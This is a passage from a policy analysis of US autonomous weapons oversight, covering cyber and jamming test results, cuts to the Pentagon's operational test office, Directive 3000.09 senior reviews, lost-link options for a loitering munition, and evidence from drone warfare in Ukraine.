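Some program officials objected that the tests were too hard, because the testers received design information and access that an enemy wouldn't have. The test organizations and the National Security Agency replied that an enemy faces none of the testers' limits on time and money, so the extra help makes the test more realistic. That reply is convincing for a loitering munition, since an enemy may capture one intact.

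The auditors also found that many officials believed their weapons were secure, including some whose programs had never had a cyber assessment. As evidence, the officials cited the list of controls they had installed. An authorization to operate relies heavily on the same kind of list, which is a good reason to put more weight on the results of attempts to break in.

Contracts were part of the problem. In a 2021 follow-up, the GAO examined five programs and found that three had awarded contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. Only the Air Force had service-wide guidance on writing such requirements. Without them, a contractor may have no duty to build in protection, and adding it later costs more.

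GAO's auditors returned to testing policy in December 2025 and made 13 recommendations, including involving testers earlier and repeating tests more often. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. In August 2026, members of the armed services committees complained in a letter that the department had not yet addressed any of them (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

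### Are newer weapons doing better?

The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) publishes totals each year, most recently in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), which covers the year to September 2025. In the table, "survivable" means the office judged a system able to withstand the attacks it is likely to face, whether by missile, radio signal or computer intrusion. "Suitable" covers matters such as reliability, safety and training.

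| Verdict | Fiscal 2016–2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective | 89 of 167 (53%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Suitable | 77 of 159 (48%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |
| Survivable | 40 of 132 (30%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

Of the six systems that fell short on survivability in 2025, four failed and two passed in part, mainly because of cyber vulnerabilities.

The rise from 30% to 50% is encouraging, but twelve systems are too few to establish a trend. If the true rate were still 30%, six or more of twelve systems would prove survivable by chance about one year in eight. The office also judges a different mix of systems each year. Ten of the 28 evaluations it published in 2025 lacked the data for a full verdict because they drew on early testing or early fielding. Weapons that the Pentagon rushes into service are therefore more likely to be missing from these percentages.

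The office judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in 6 and inadequate in 4, proportions close to those of the previous nine years. Programs still limit the tests by putting some networks or subsystems off limits to cyber testers, as they did in tests from the 2010s.

Testers try jamming and other electronic attacks less often than cyber-attacks, so there is less evidence on them. DOT&E found in fiscal 2023 that "relatively simple" cyber-attacks delivered by radio had caused critical disruptions to missions. This finding bears directly on drones, because such attacks enter a system through its antenna instead of a network cable, and a loitering munition with a radio link and a navigation receiver has at least two antennas. Congress has also asked DOT&E about "serious deficiencies" in how well military systems that use radio frequencies withstand electronic attack.

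The results on jamming are probably too optimistic because testers lack equipment. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the 2025 annual report, calls for more emitters that can imitate a modern enemy's jamming of satellite navigation and data links. Recent electronic warfare programs for ships had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated. The office also wants more mock enemy vehicles with realistic camouflage and decoys, which the Army would need to find out whether its munition attacks plywood decoy tanks.

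### What is public about autonomous weapons

All the results so far are for conventional weapons, or for weapons whose names the auditors withheld. The annual report has entries on a few uncrewed aircraft, such as the MQ-25, which refuels other aircraft, and the MQ-4C, which monitors the sea. Both are unarmed, so the directive doesn't cover them. The report also has an entry on the Army's air-launched effects, which are small drones launched from a larger aircraft. No program title in the contents includes the word "autonomous".

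Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing that a particular paint scheme defeats a munition in 40% of dives, for example, would help an enemy defeat it. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the 2023 requirement for AI that resists deception has improved any weapon. In 2025 the office completed a study for the Senate Armed Services Committee on how to test whether AI systems survive attack, which suggests that lawmakers were also unsure whether the requirement had worked.

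Test results for conventional weapons are fairly good evidence about hacking autonomous ones, because both have the same kinds of computers, radios and update channels. A default password is as dangerous in a drone as in a ship. The results are almost no evidence about fooling a recognition model, because an attacker can do that without breaking into anything.

The testers have said they are poorly equipped for this work. According to *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025), they wrote in their previous annual report that they lacked the right facilities, tools and expertise for AI, cyber and electronic warfare, although new testing manuals should help. A year later, DOT&E was still asking for a realistic simulated range for autonomous systems and for staff who could measure the performance and risk of AI. It also wanted more cyber red teams, and wanted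 those teams to know more about AI and systems that exchange data by radio.

### After a bad result

The operational test office recommends fixes, but other officials decide whether to field the weapon. Congress requires an operational test before mass production, but by then troops may already be using early copies.

The F-35 fighter shows how long that gap can be. The Marine Corps declared its first F-35 squadron ready for combat in 2015, but DOT&E didn't complete its report on the jet's main operational test until early 2024, in time to inform the decision on full-rate production. Testing delayed a formal milestone because the office needed a new simulator to create enough realistic threats, but it didn't keep the aircraft out of service.

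A newer case is the AARGM-ER, a Navy missile that homes in on enemy radars. The aviation news outlet FlightGlobal reports that only one of its three tests against simulated air defenses in fiscal 2025 succeeded. The program delayed further tests while engineers worked on the problems. The office still expects the missile to reach initial operational capability, planned for early fiscal 2027, before its main operational test. These were performance failures, not cyber ones, but a weapon with a security flaw could also reach that milestone before its main operational test.

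The office has more power before a test than after it, because it approves the test plans. In fiscal 2025, it rejected one test plan and one overall test strategy, both because the programs had not provided enough resources to check their simulations. It approved 87 test plans and often attached conditions to its approvals, for example when a plan to test survivability was incomplete.

For cyber flaws in particular, public records mostly don't cover what happened after testing. The 2018 study concentrated on weapons in development, so it doesn't show how many went into service with the flaws that testers exploited. None of this public evidence includes a weapon that the Pentagon kept out of service because it failed a cyber test.

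There is a reasonable argument for fielding a weapon that has failed such a test, provided the flaws are then fixed. Engineers can often repair software after delivery, which is much harder with a wing or a warhead, and the weapon may replace an older one that is just as easy to hack. The argument doesn't hold for a program that fixes only 1 flaw in 20.

### Who does the testing

During development, the program, its contractor and the service's engineers do most of the cyber testing that the department requires. A Pentagon office for developmental testing sponsors a cross-service working group on testing methods, according to Department of War material. Each service then uses its own organization for operational tests. The Pentagon's operational test office approves test plans for programs on its oversight list, evaluates the results and reports to the secretary and Congress. It also runs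 a Cyber Assessment Program, which imitates enemy hackers during combatant commands' exercises.

The office's independence matters because the service that tests a weapon usually also wants to buy it. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons, including the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam.

On 27 May 2025, Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that its civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. The order also ended its contractor support. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives authorized civilian posts by area:

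| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber Assessment Program | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The May column totals 89, not 126, so the two counts don't cover quite the same posts, but both show 30 posts after the cut. By January 2026 the office had regained 15 posts, and the cyber program was almost back to its former size. The land area, which would presumably oversee the Army's munition, had regained only one of the 15 posts it lost.

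The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programs had ended or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. If the list has stayed at 173, there were two or three programs per civilian post before the staff cut, nearly six just after it and slightly under four in January.

The office's evaluators told GAO that they had taken on more programs, some in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. Breaking Defense notes that electronic warfare was one of the fields where they lacked expertise. The evaluators had just lost most of their colleagues, so they had an interest in warning of this risk, and GAO did not identify a weapon that had been fielded with such shortfalls. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. But some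 harm had already occurred, including about two months without proper access to test data after work on a support contract stopped.

Fast-track programs may be the larger gap in oversight. In February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 efforts in the "middle tier", a route for rapid prototyping and fielding, were on the oversight list, according to GAO figures cited by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that this route falls outside the testing office's formal mandate. A loitering munition on the fast track would still need cyber tests, but the Army might be the only one to assess the results.

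### Two arguments about the cuts

Hegseth's memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), justifies the change by citing an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" slowing the delivery of good weapons to troops. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reports a claimed saving of $300 million a year. Delays do harm troops, and some testing by contractors, the services and the Pentagon surely overlaps. The office's leadership now wants to combine those tests to find problems earlier, when they are cheaper to fix.

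In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior defense officials accepted that the cuts could speed up fielding but feared losing independent oversight. In their August 2026 letter, the lawmakers demanded the studies behind the decision and the $300 million figure. Congress had already ordered a report on how the reorganization affected testing, due within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act. Military Times reports that the office had not submitted it as of May.

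The letter also cites a budget cut of almost 80%, which was planned in 2025, but Congress did not make that cut. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) shows $336.1 million enacted for operational testing in fiscal 2026, slightly less than the $348.7 million the year before. But for fiscal 2027, the department requested $112.4 million, a cut of two-thirds. Congress had not yet passed that year's defense appropriations when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the budget request.

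The request is hard to reconcile with two steps taken in Congress. The 2026 defense authorization act requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties, and a Senate committee has proposed that the office check autonomous weapons against adaptive enemies (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

The public may also see less of the office's work. On 30 July 2026, it removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group that has archived them. The department said this was to strengthen "operational security". The reports were unclassified, and on 17 August anyone who knew their addresses could still open them on the site.

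## Does the threat of jamming lead to less autonomy or more?

So far, jamming has led to more autonomy in how weapons steer but has done much less to change who picks the target. In Ukraine, more and more drones guide themselves through the last part of an attack, usually after a person has chosen what to hit. People disagree about whether a weapon should also choose targets when its link fails, and both sides cite the threat of enemy interference.

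### One flaw, many weapons

Scharre (2016) makes the case for less autonomy in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, which he wrote after leaving the Pentagon. He judges a weapon by its "damage potential", the harm it could do between when it starts to fail and when a person can correct it. This depends on the weapon's warhead, amount of ammunition, range and speed, and on how long it takes someone to step in.

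He compares two weapons that home in on radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes toward a known or likely radar. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If the same fault made both mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would have far more time and space to find one. Each can hit only one wrong target. An operator who learns of the fault can stop launching, but may not be able to recall the Harpies already in the air. A reusable autonomous drone with several missiles would be worse, because it could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

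Because weapons of one type share their software, the risk multiplies across the fleet. People make mistakes too, but thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. For Scharre, the worst outcome is "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack friendly forces, and he expects enemies to try to cause it.

His main military example is the Patriot air defense system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in only 11 engagements. Few encounters led to a mistake, but with 60 batteries and 41,000 coalition sorties, there were millions of chances to make one. A weapon that attacked a friend once in 10,000 encounters might look safe in testing, but it would attack friends 200 times in two million encounters.

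Scharre credits the Patriot crews with keeping individual errors from becoming a mass shootdown. The record only partly supports him. People were in the loop for both shootdowns, and the second came little more than a week after the first, even though the Army had put the batteries on standby in between. The two shootdowns had different causes. A person in the loop seems to be a weak safeguard against making an error the first time, but a much better one against repeating it many times.

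Some designers might want to cut the radio link to keep hackers out. Scharre thinks this would be "a strange choice". Malware could still get in during maintenance, for example on a USB drive, and nobody could then retake control of the weapon in flight. The chance of a hack would fall somewhat, but a successful one could do far more damage.

### When the radio link is the weak point

CSIS, by contrast, argues that the threat of jamming is a reason for more autonomy. Most of today's drones need a continuous link to an operator to fly, navigate, identify targets and fire. Jamming, hills, distance or the curvature of the Earth can cut that link, and most drones then crash or drift off course. If a weapon needs a person's approval for every attack, an enemy can prevent attacks by jamming the link.

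These arguments conflict less than they seem to. Scharre's is mainly about choosing targets, while CSIS's is about everything an operator does over the link. A weapon can navigate without satellite signals and follow a vehicle that a person has marked, and still not choose a target itself. The arguments do conflict when the link fails before the operator has picked a target.

Jamming may not cut the link completely. Scharre points out that capable militaries can use jam-resistant radios, though with less range and bandwidth. A person in a nearby vehicle could approve a target from a single image, which needs much less bandwidth than live video.

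### The 2012 rule on lost communications

The Department of Defense's original 2012 directive addressed this conflict directly. It required that semi-autonomous weapons carried on, or built into, uncrewed platforms be designed so that, if communications degraded or failed, they did "not autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an authorized operator had not already selected. An armed drone that lost its link could finish attacking a tank its operator had marked, but it could not select and attack another. It is less clear whether the rule covered a one-way loitering munition, because the text lists platforms and munitions separately.

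The rule was a condition for skipping senior review, not a ban, so a service that wanted its drones to pick new targets after losing contact could still ask for the two approvals.

The Department of Defense's 2023 text has no such sentence, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has much the same effect, because it still covers only weapons intended to engage targets that an operator has selected. A drone that could be set to pick new targets when jammed would therefore need senior review under either text.

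The 2023 text dropped a specific duty to design for the loss of the link. That 2012 rule covered what the weapon would do, whereas the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what people intend it to do. Suppose a software fault makes a drone treat every vehicle in view as an approved target whenever its link drops. That design would have broken the 2012 rule, but under the 2023 text the drone still counts as semi-autonomous because nobody intended the fault. A tester who objected would have to rely on the general duty to minimize failures, including those caused by "communications degradation".

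The limits on time and area help a little, because a jammed weapon that exceeds them can't get further input from its operator and so must end the engagement. But losing the communications link alone doesn't trigger this requirement.

The gap is probably wider for operator-supervised weapons. The 2012 text exempted these from senior review only if they defended crewed sites and platforms, where, as Scharre noted in 2016, crews had wired connections to the weapon and could physically shut it down. The 2023 exemptions also cover weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, and networked weapons located away from the base they protect. Supervision of those weapons may depend on a radio link, and the directive does not specify what they must do if an enemy jams it. A reviewer could argue that a gun that keeps firing after its operator has lost contact is no longer operator-supervised and so loses its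 exemption. The program could reply that the definition requires only that the weapon be designed to let operators step in.

### Evidence from Ukraine

Reliable counts of drones lost to jamming are hard to find. The nearest figure comes from Jajcay (2025), *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, by a Slovak volunteer who spent six months on a Ukrainian attack-drone team in 2024 and 2025. His team flew first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by live video. Jalopnik's *Why Cheap FPV Drones Aren't The Future Of Airpower* reports that he put the overall success rate of their strike missions at 20–30%. Jamming therefore stopped at most 70–80% of missions, and the true share must be lower because broken parts and trees blocking the signal also caused failures.

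Since then, AI terminal guidance, software that steers a drone through its final approach even if the pilot has lost contact, has spread quickly. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that short-range FPV drones began getting it on a large scale in 2025, followed in 2026 by fixed-wing drones that attack supply lines up to about 150 miles behind the contested zone. Axe believes the technology has largely solved the problem that disillusioned Jajcay, though this would be easier to judge with a new success rate to compare with the old one.

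In most of these drones, a person still chooses the target. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2026) describes a system that finds possible targets and waits for the operator to confirm which are real before the AI takes over. Under the directive, a drone used this way is semi-autonomous. *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026), from the Ukrainian research center KSE Institute, likewise found in March that military AI was "still mainly human-in-the-loop".

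CSIS writes that nobody has fielded complete autonomy on a drone and that Russia's V2U has come closest, but the same paper later describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". In the July 2026 strike on the Zaporizhzhia gas station, onboard software apparently picked the exact object to hit, which suggests that software is starting to take over part of target selection. Armies would have reason to automate even without jamming, because a typical strike by a single FPV drone takes three to six people, according to CSIS.

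Fiber-optic control protects a drone from jamming while keeping a person in charge. The drone unspools a hair-thin glass cable that carries the pilot's commands and the video. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army's research center based on 38 interviews, traces the first documented use to Russian drones on 7 March 2024. Ukraine copied it within a week. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that his company had already built one in 2022, when 500 meters of cable cost $1,000. Typical range was 15–25 kilometers in January 2026, and later reports mention 40–50. By April 2026, 32% of Ukrainian drones and 24% of Russian ones used fiber, according to StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026).

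The cable's spool is heavy, which leaves less room for explosives, and the cable can catch on trees. In the woods of the Kursk region, Russian pilots had to fly slowly enough that Ukrainian soldiers could shoot the drones down with shotguns. The cable also limits how long a drone can search. A drone circling at 100 kilometers an hour lays 50 kilometers of cable in half an hour, about the longest range in most of those reports. Pilots partly get around this by landing the drone near a road and waiting for a vehicle.

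Ordinary radio has withstood jamming better than one might expect from the case for autonomy. In *Eyewitness to war*, Schwennesen found that frequency-hopping control links had kept Ukraine's small drones working despite Russian jamming. The video signal remained an acute weakness. Molloy reports that drones relied mainly on two frequency bands in 2023, but by 2025 they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, a wider range than the jammers along the front could cover.

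In March 2026, Ukrainian operators remotely controlled interceptor drones to destroy Russian Shahed attack drones, and the following month Ukraine's defense minister announced plans to expand remote control over distances of hundreds or even thousands of kilometers. Russia has since put jammers on some Shaheds to disrupt the interceptors, with mixed early results, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones*. A Ukrainian serviceman told Molloy that every producer was working on fully autonomous interceptors, "but they are not there yet". If the jammers improve, producers will have a stronger reason to finish developing autonomous interceptors.

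### Speed is a separate argument

The Pentagon's case for full autonomy rests mostly on speed. In April 2026 it approved, without announcing it, a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how US forces decide what to attack. Bloomberg News obtained the document, and NDTV carried its report in June. According to the doctrine, the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It anticipates a shift from people starting actions to AI starting them while people monitor. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight.

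Asked about the report, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This does not strictly contradict the doctrine, because the official described current practice and the doctrine describes a possible future. The official presumably wasn't counting older automatic defenses such as the Navy's Phalanx gun. But the assurance goes further than Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a human in the loop.

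A cable or a better radio restores the operator's control when the problem is jamming, but neither helps if missiles arrive faster than a person can approve each shot. The doctrine's intermediate arrangement, in which AI acts while people monitor it, still needs a working link, so an enemy could leave the weapons unmonitored by jamming that link.

### What should the munition do when its link drops?

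The Army would have to settle this for its loitering munition before the first flight. The options for the operator-picks version are:

| Response to a lost link | Who chooses the target | Senior review under the 2023 text? | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Break off and crash on empty ground | Nobody | No | A cheap jammer protects the enemy's tanks |
| Fly on and try to reconnect | The operator, if the link returns | No | The battery runs out, or the enemy shoots the munition down |
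| Finish the attack on a marked vehicle | The operator | No | Nobody can call the attack off |
| Pick a new vehicle | The munition | Yes | Many munitions make the same mistake |

How much each option gains depends on where the jamming happens. Suppose the Army launches 100 munitions and jamming cuts the link to 60 of them. If the jammers are mounted on the tanks, the link will probably fail late, after the operator has marked a vehicle. Breaking off would leave 40 attacks, while using terminal guidance to finish the attacks on marked vehicles would restore all 100, so letting the munitions pick new targets would add nothing. If the enemy jams the whole search area, the link fails before the operator has seen a tank, and terminal guidance doesn't help. The 60 munitions can then either break off, which leaves 40 attacks, or pick their own targets, which allows up to 100.

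Finishing a marked attack is the easiest option to defend, but it gives up the last chance to call it off. Scharre recounts how, in the 1999 Kosovo war, an American F-15E crew was steering a weapon by its onboard camera toward a suspected radar site in Serbia. Twelve seconds before impact the picture sharpened, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. If jamming had cut the link ten seconds before impact, software locked onto the target would have hit the church. A time limit would reduce this risk. For example, the munition could finish an attack only if the operator had marked the vehicle in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it would try to reconnect, and break off if that failed.

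Letting a munition pick a new target whenever its link fails adds a danger, because the enemy can then choose when to remove the operator from the decision by jamming the link. An enemy who had found a way to make friendly trucks look like armored vehicles could wait until the munitions were overhead, then jam them so that one after another made the same mistake. The operators would also lose their video, so they might first hear about it from the troops under attack.

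The version in which the munition picks its own targets has a related problem. An operator could use an abort button to stop a bad attack, but the button doesn't work when the link is jammed. If the munition then breaks off the attack, the Army loses the main benefit of letting it choose targets, which is that it can work without a link. If it carries on, nobody is supervising it in the conditions the Army bought it for.

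The Army can still limit the damage at launch. Each munition can destroy only one vehicle, so the worst case depends on how many the Army has launched by the time somebody notices the mistake. If it sent five into an area and checked the results with a reconnaissance drone before sending the next five, an error common to all the munitions would cause at most about five wrong attacks. But the Army would lose much of the speed and numbers that make such weapons attractive. In open desert with no friendly troops or civilians nearby, a commander could reasonably send all 100 at once. Near a town or a moving front line, breaking off the attack is the better default, even though it lets some tanks escape.

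## Has the directive ever stopped or delayed a weapon?

There is no publicly known case of senior review stopping or delaying a weapon. As of March 2019, more than six years after the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, no weapon had been required to go through the review, and since 2023 officials have refused to say whether any has. The directive may still have held weapons back, because some officers wrongly believed it bans autonomous weapons and others may have been unwilling to face the review.

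### What officials have said

The clearest statement is from a spokesperson, who said in 2019 that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) gives two possible reasons: either no program had the mix of autonomy and lethality that triggers the review, or those that did had received waivers. The statement would also be true if a program had changed its design to avoid the review.

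The Congressional Research Service was more cautious. Human Rights Watch quotes its primer, first issued in 2019, as saying that "no weapon system is known to have gone through" the review. The reason given was that the United States was not known to be developing such weapons. The March 2026 edition omits the quoted statement, but that doesn't show that a review has taken place. The Congressional Research Service may have cut a claim it could no longer check.

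Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, made a stronger claim in 2022 in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. He wrote that no organization in the department "has even tried" to get a weapon through the review, and considered this perhaps the strongest proof of the review's rigor. But organizations may also not have tried because they didn't want such a weapon.

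Officials became less open after revising the directive. At a briefing for civil society groups in January 2023, one said the department was "constantly having conversations" about which weapons the directive covered, but that he couldn't comment on individual ones. That August, a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy said the department had "started" the process, but that the details were "not unclassified", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). This is the best public sign that reviews may have begun, though the expert could have meant the new working group's first meetings. A spokesperson later declined to add anything and gave no reason.

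### The reports that Congress ordered

Congress has since required the Pentagon to answer this question, at least in private, through a yearly report to the defense committees on lethal autonomous weapons. The requirement is part of the 2025 defense authorization act. The report must list the weapons that senior officials have approved, with dates, and those that are under review, received waivers or failed to win approval, according to DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024). The first report was due on 31 December 2025, and the requirement ends in 2029.

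The main text of each report must be unclassified, but the Pentagon doesn't have to publish it and may put details in a classified annex. The secretary decides which years the first report covers, according to the summary of *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The Congressional Research Service described the requirement in March and April 2026 but gave no figures from a report. The public therefore doesn't know how many weapons have gone through senior review, though members of the defense committees may.

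Even a complete report might not explain a refusal. The 2025 act requires lists and dates, but not reasons. The 2026 act added legal reviews to the report, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, but not the results of cyber tests or trials against decoys. If the three officials turned down the Army's loitering munition because a red team had hijacked it, the report could list the refusal without mentioning the hijacking.

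### Replicator

The Replicator drone program looked likely to test senior review. Hicks announced it in August 2023, seven months after approving the revised directive. The aim was to field several thousand cheap, expendable autonomous drones and vessels within two years, mainly to keep pace with China.

Hicks said that the Replicator systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapon systems, and a drone that flies itself may leave the choice of target to a person. A spokeswoman would not tell Bajak (2023, *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*) whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon.

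Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that Replicator was "limping along" by 2025. Members of Congress had criticized its stalled progress, and it lacked a permanent home and steady funding. The Pentagon later dissolved it. These problems are common in new defense programs, and none suggests that senior review delayed Replicator, although "stalled progress" could have many causes.

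Hicks and Sherman (2026) argue in *Move Fast and Scale*, an insiders' history, that the core of Replicator survived under other names. Its successor, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the Pentagon then requested about $54 billion for it for fiscal 2027, according to CSIS. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous and robotic systems (*Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, The Straits Times). The directive may have stopped or delayed individual weapons, but it hasn't kept the Pentagon from planning to spend heavily on autonomy.

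### Why are there so few known reviews?

Possibly no program got far enough to need a senior review. The directive doesn't restrict research or early prototypes, and in 2023 even the most advanced programs, such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the Navy's Sea Hunter ship, were still experiments. Many projects never leave that stage. Hicks and Sherman describe a Pentagon effort that tested 23 experimental projects in the field, and only nine were mature enough to hand over to the services. If the other 14 had been autonomous weapons, they would have dropped out before the first senior review.

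Immature technology can't be the whole explanation. Allen points out that the Harpy, an Israeli munition that hunts for radars, is decades old and that its maker openly calls it autonomous. Such a weapon needs only ordinary software, so the United States could probably have built one in 2012, and it would have needed senior review. The services either didn't want one or didn't want to seek approval for it.

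The technology has also advanced. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, said in a March 2026 interview with Schneider (*Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*) that engineers could now train an algorithm to recognize Russian tanks and put it in a loitering munition, which would search an area and attack any tank it found. Such a weapon would be essentially the same as the version of the Army's munition that picks its own targets.

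Another possibility is that programs design their weapons to stay exempt from senior review. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025), the Collaborative Combat Aircraft is meant to fly largely by itself while a human pilot oversees its use of force. The Air Force may have chosen this design for purely military reasons, but it also avoids the review.

A program could make that choice without anyone outside noticing. Suppose that under jamming, the version in which the munition picks the target would destroy 60 tanks for every 100 launched, and the version in which the operator picks would destroy 45. The munition-picks version needs two approvals, which might take six months each. A program manager who has promised the Army a weapon within two years may well choose the other one. The directive would then have changed what the Army fields, even though the three officials never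 saw the proposal and the count of reviews was still zero.

The exemptions may also be wider than they look. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that in the 2023 exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work." A robot dog that carries supplies could have an automatic cannon to protect itself, and if it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without senior approval. This exemption didn't exist in 2019, so it can't explain that year's statement.

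The services may also stretch the semi-autonomous label, which depends on what people intend a weapon to do. Horowitz describes a difficult case, a future air-to-air missile that turns on a camera after launch and uses AI to look for a target. He compares it with today's radar-guided missiles and says the main difference is a "smarter" seeker. A program could use the same comparison to argue that its missile is semi-autonomous, like today's homing missiles. The argument gets weaker as the missile searches a larger area, because the pilot is then less likely to have selected the aircraft it finds.

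Human Rights Watch mentions a similar complaint about early armed drones, which critics thought had escaped proper review because they first entered service unarmed, for surveillance. Kahn observes that the 2023 text rules this out for autonomous functions by requiring senior review when a modification adds them to an existing system. Tan describes weapons that could act autonomously but serve as semi-autonomous ones. This could mean that the semi-autonomous label is being stretched, but it could equally mean that crews use the weapons exactly as the label requires.

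The most direct testimony supports the remaining possibility, that the directive discouraged proposals. In February 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". That was wrong, and the directive exempts many weapons in his own field from senior review. Two months later, General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, said he believed current policy put a human in the decision to use lethal force against a person. Kahn reports that some leaders in the department treated the directive as a de facto barrier.

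The revision didn't end the confusion. Horowitz wrote in 2025 that myths about the directive were still holding the military back, through "fear of bureaucratic constraints, rather than the state of the technology". In June 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a Defense Department official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive doesn't require a human in the loop. The official may have wanted to reassure the public, but a program manager who read the statement could easily conclude that the directive prohibited the version of the munition that picks its own targets.

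The testimony is incomplete because none of these people names a weapon that somebody gave up on. Horowitz also has a stake in why programs avoid the review, since his office rewrote the policy. The policy is sound if programs avoid the review because they misunderstand it, but it is itself the obstacle if they understand it and expect a year of delay.

Allen warned that a formidable barrier could become "an insurmountable one" if a weapon needed a new senior review every time engineers retrained its AI model. The Department of Defense's 2023 rule on modified weapons partly addresses this by requiring a new review only when changes take a weapon outside the scope of its earlier approval. That gives a program good reason to ask for a broad scope the first time, for instance "armored vehicles in any terrain" instead of "tanks in open desert". A broad approval would let the Army respond quickly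 to new camouflage, but it would also let later versions enter service without another review by the three officials.

### What evidence would settle it?

These explanations can all be partly true, and each would leave different traces in the Pentagon's files.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| No program got far enough | Requirements documents in which no service asks for a weapon that picks its own targets |
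| Programs designed their weapons to stay exempt | Early designs that pick targets, and later ones that add an operator's choice in order to avoid review |
| Services stretched the semi-autonomous label | Exemption records that call a weapon semi-autonomous, and test data in which it attacks targets nobody selected |
| The directive discouraged proposals | Messages in which officials drop an idea because they expect a long review or believe in a ban |
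| Reviews took place in secret | Approvals or refusals in the yearly reports to Congress |

Much of this material should already exist in the written records of exemptions and in the working group's advice to programs. Government auditors could read a sample of those records and publish the totals without naming a weapon. One especially useful total would be the number of programs that asked the working group for advice and then changed their designs.

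The best guess from current public evidence is that, up to 2019, few people in the military services wanted an autonomous weapon enough to find out what the review involved. There is too little evidence to guess about the years since 2023.

### Did any case turn on hacking or deception?

There is no public case in which tampering, cybersecurity or spoofing decided a senior review. Because no review results are public, this is weak evidence of how seriously the reviewers take these threats. A program with weak security might also have failed ordinary testing, or fixed the problem during it, before reaching senior review.

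The closest thing to evidence of delay concerns the ordinary authorization to operate. Starting in 2021, Hicks's team identified more than 40 barriers to innovation in the department. Hicks and Sherman list "loosening restrictions on authority to operate" among the reforms that followed. The Pentagon's leaders evidently thought this approval was slowing useful technology, though not necessarily weapons.

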